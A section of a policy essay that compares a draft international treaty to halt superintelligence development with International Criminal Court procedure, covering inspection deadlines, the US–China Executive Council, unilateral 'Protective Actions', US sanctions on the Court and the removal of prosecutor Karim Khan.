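The draft treaty's deadlines would be very short for a criminal court. Under Article XI, a government accused of breaking the agreement must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days for an explanation. Under Article X, a country must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call for a challenge inspection. The ICC's case against Duterte took more than five years from the request to investigate to the opening of the trial.

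Scher and colleagues hope rulings will come quickly enough for governments to wait for them before acting on their own. But these deadlines bind only the accused government. Articles X and XI set no time limit for the Council, which could spend months deciding whether to order an inspection. Preliminary examinations, the first stage of the Court's process, also have no deadline.

For software, even 24 hours may be too long. The draft lets officials watch the site during that time and search people and vehicles that leave, but this would work better for missiles than for a computer file. A large model might take up two terabytes, which the developer could copy to another country in less than half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. An inspection order should therefore also require the site to disconnect from outside networks at once, and inspectors could check the network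 operator's records to see whether it did.

Short deadlines work best for simple factual questions. Five days may be enough for a government to explain why a building contains undeclared chips, but not for testers to find out what a half-trained model could do. If an agreement required both answers within days, officials would have to guess what the model could do or quietly accept weaker evidence than the agreement called for.

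### Independent judges or a council of states

No government can veto an ICC arrest warrant. Under the draft treaty, by contrast, an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would decide on inspections and violations. The Council could order a challenge inspection only if all its members agreed, and it could order at most twenty a year in any one country unless its members agreed to change the limit. The country under suspicion and the country that asked for the inspection would both have to approve the inspectors.

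Neither the United States nor China could therefore face a challenge inspection at home without its own consent. The draft requires "credible information" for an inspection, but in these two countries, which have the most advanced AI developers, the government under suspicion would have to find the information credible, and that government might own the data centre.

This arrangement has serious arguments in its favor. The United States and China would probably not join an agreement that let outsiders order searches of their most sensitive sites, and Scher and colleagues designed the Council to reflect that. An independent panel could order an inspection in Texas or Shanghai, but it could not make either government admit the inspectors. An inspection that both governments have approved already has the backing of the two states best able to enforce the agreement. To protect against abuse,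 Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement when the technology for checking compliance can be used to enforce it. The draft also gives both countries all the agency's information and lets each run its own checks, so each would have some grounds for judging the other's refusal.

The states that founded the ICC chose independent judges, and the United States, China and Russia have not joined. An AI agreement without the United States and China would leave out most of the developers it was meant to control. The draft treaty is more realistic on this point than the Rome Statute, but it also lets its two most important members protect themselves.

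The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a possible compromise. A challenge inspection under Article IX goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An AI agreement could let an independent panel decide whether the evidence met the threshold, and let its Council stop the inspection only by a vote with published reasons. The Council would need more members first, because if China accused the United States, neither could vote and no other members would remain. Even a good procedure may go unused, and no member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

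### When a state acts alone

Article XII of the draft covers cases where inspections and diplomacy fail. If there is "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to, any member may take "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging AI development with cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force.

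Under the draft, these actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the state should first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping as soon as security permits. It may not use the danger as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members agree not to retaliate if it follows these rules, and the Council reviews each action.

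This arrangement departs sharply from the Court's rising thresholds. The draft requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for an air strike, which is almost the same standard. The United States and China must both approve an inspection in advance, but a state can launch a strike without anyone's approval. The Council might not review the strike until after the damage is done, and because the Council acts by consensus, either country could block a finding against itself.

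Scher and colleagues reply that a government that fears for its survival will act regardless of any treaty. They argue that stating the conditions openly strengthens deterrence and makes misuse less likely. Their precedents include the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They are right that leaving force out of the agreement would not prevent its use.

But some precedents were serious mistakes. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over banned weapons that United Nations inspectors had not found and that turned out not to exist. A mistaken strike on a Chinese or American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. If that war would be as bad as the danger the strike was meant to prevent, the error-cost formula gives a threshold of 50 per cent, and "credible evidence" could mean a much lower probability. The legal basis is also doubtful.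 The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and states disagree about whether it allows force against a threat that has not yet materialised.

A safer clause would require a state to show an independent panel substantial grounds before using force, with a hearing at 48 hours' notice. If the danger was likely to arrive before the hearing, the clause could let the state act first but require it to present its evidence afterwards. A frightened government might ignore the panel, but it would have more trouble persuading allies to help with a strike the panel had found unjustified.

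### What a standard of proof cannot secure

#### Warrants without arrests

The Court depends on states for arrests, and Akane counted 32 public warrants that nobody had carried out. Its judges have issued warrants for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin (UN News, 2026), and for Benjamin Netanyahu, who was Israel's prime minister when they issued his in 2024. Al-Bashir remained president of Sudan for ten years after the first warrant for his arrest.

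Stronger evidence would probably not have changed this. The judges had already found reasonable grounds, and governments that refuse to arrest a powerful leader usually do so because of alliances, trade or fear of retaliation. Similarly, an AI agency could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a country was hiding a training run and still be unable to stop it.

#### Sanctions against the Court

On 9 October 2026, the United States extended its sanctions from individual officials to the Court itself. The sanctions block the Court's assets and restrict its dealings with Americans. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) quotes the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, saying that the measures would cut off the Court's resources, "crippling its ability to operate". A licence valid for 180 days, until early April 2027, allows the transactions needed to keep the Court running. The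 State Department said this would give member states time to make progress on American concerns.

The United States had already sanctioned more than a dozen people, including Akane. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the Court's judges are suing the American government over the sanctions against them.

The United States objects mainly to the Court's claim of jurisdiction over Americans and Israelis, whose countries never joined, so better evidence against a suspect cannot settle the dispute. An AI agency could be even more exposed to American pressure, since it would probably need American chips, software and cloud services to test models.

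#### The removal of the Prosecutor

A standard of proof cannot keep the official who gathers the evidence in office either. On 24 July 2026 the Court's member states removed Karim Khan over allegations of sexual misconduct towards a member of his staff, which he denies. He was the first chief prosecutor they had removed, and the dispute was partly about how much proof the states needed.

ABILA (2026), a statement by a committee of the American Branch of the International Law Association, relies on media reports for the first stages of the misconduct case against ICC prosecutor Karim Khan. United Nations investigators interviewed witnesses and collected more than 5,000 pages of evidence. A panel of outside judges then reviewed the material. Middle East Eye's *ICC governing bureau to pursue case against Karim Khan despite judges ruling* quotes the panel's conclusion that there was "insufficient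 evidence" for a finding of misconduct beyond reasonable doubt. The Bureau, a committee of 21 member states that had appointed the panel, still concluded that misconduct had occurred. Xinhua's *ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan removed from office over alleged sexual misconduct* (2026) reports that 82 member states then voted for removal.

Opinio Juris' *The Standard of Proof in ICC Disciplinary Proceedings* (2026) argues that the case required proof beyond reasonable doubt. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization hears the Court's employment disputes and requires that standard before an employer may punish misconduct. The United Nations' appeals tribunal requires only "clear and convincing evidence" for a dismissal, because nobody's liberty is at stake.

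Just Security's *Before the Assembly*, whose authors favoured removal, compares the decision to an impeachment vote. In their view, Article 46 of the Statute gives the decision to the member states, so the panel could only advise them. The panel had also heard no witnesses, which made it hard to judge who was telling the truth.

The argument about who decides is convincing, but it does not settle how sure the states had to be. Article 46 allows removal for serious misconduct, so somebody has to find that it happened. The states voted behind closed doors, and 82 governments could each have applied a different standard. Just Security also criticises the Court for having no independent procedure in place beforehand. For example, the Bureau had planned separate votes on misconduct and removal but combined them in June, a month before the decision.

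An AI agreement would need to settle such matters before anyone made an accusation. In February 2026, the International Labour Organization's tribunal set aside a dismissal at another international agency, partly because the agency's appeal board had mentioned two standards of proof without explaining what followed from them. Each body that reviews evidence under the agreement should have to state which standard it applied.

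The agreement would also need rules for removing its chief inspector. The draft treaty lets the Executive Council recall the head of its technical agency without specifying grounds or a standard of proof. Since the Council acts by consensus, neither China nor the United States could alone remove an official who had accused one of its companies. But either country could block the official from serving a second four-year term.

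### What a reasoned finding can still do

Defenders of the Court can reply that a finding may be useful even if no one enforces it at first, because governments change their minds. The Philippines left the Court in 2019, yet its police arrested Duterte in March 2025, four days after the judges issued the warrant. By then he had fallen out with the president, and the warrant gave the government a legal reason to hand him over. Abd-Al-Rahman surrendered in 2020, thirteen years after the first warrant against him.

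A finding can also influence governments not directly involved. If a panel publishes its reasons, a third country can examine them without having to trust an accuser's secret intelligence. A reasoned refusal to find a breach is useful too, because a government threatened with sanctions or an air strike could point to it.

This reply is weaker for AI because a finding that a company is training a dangerous model may be useless within months, once the training is complete, whereas a murder case can still go to trial after thirteen years.

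In another respect it is stronger, because governments can put pressure on an AI developer without arresting anyone. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that few companies make the necessary hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need. A few governments could therefore cut off a developer's supply, and a published finding would help them justify the cost to their own companies.

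Cutting off new chips would make the next model harder to train, but it would not stop a training run using chips the developer already had. To stop that run, the agency would still need the cooperation of the government that controlled the site.
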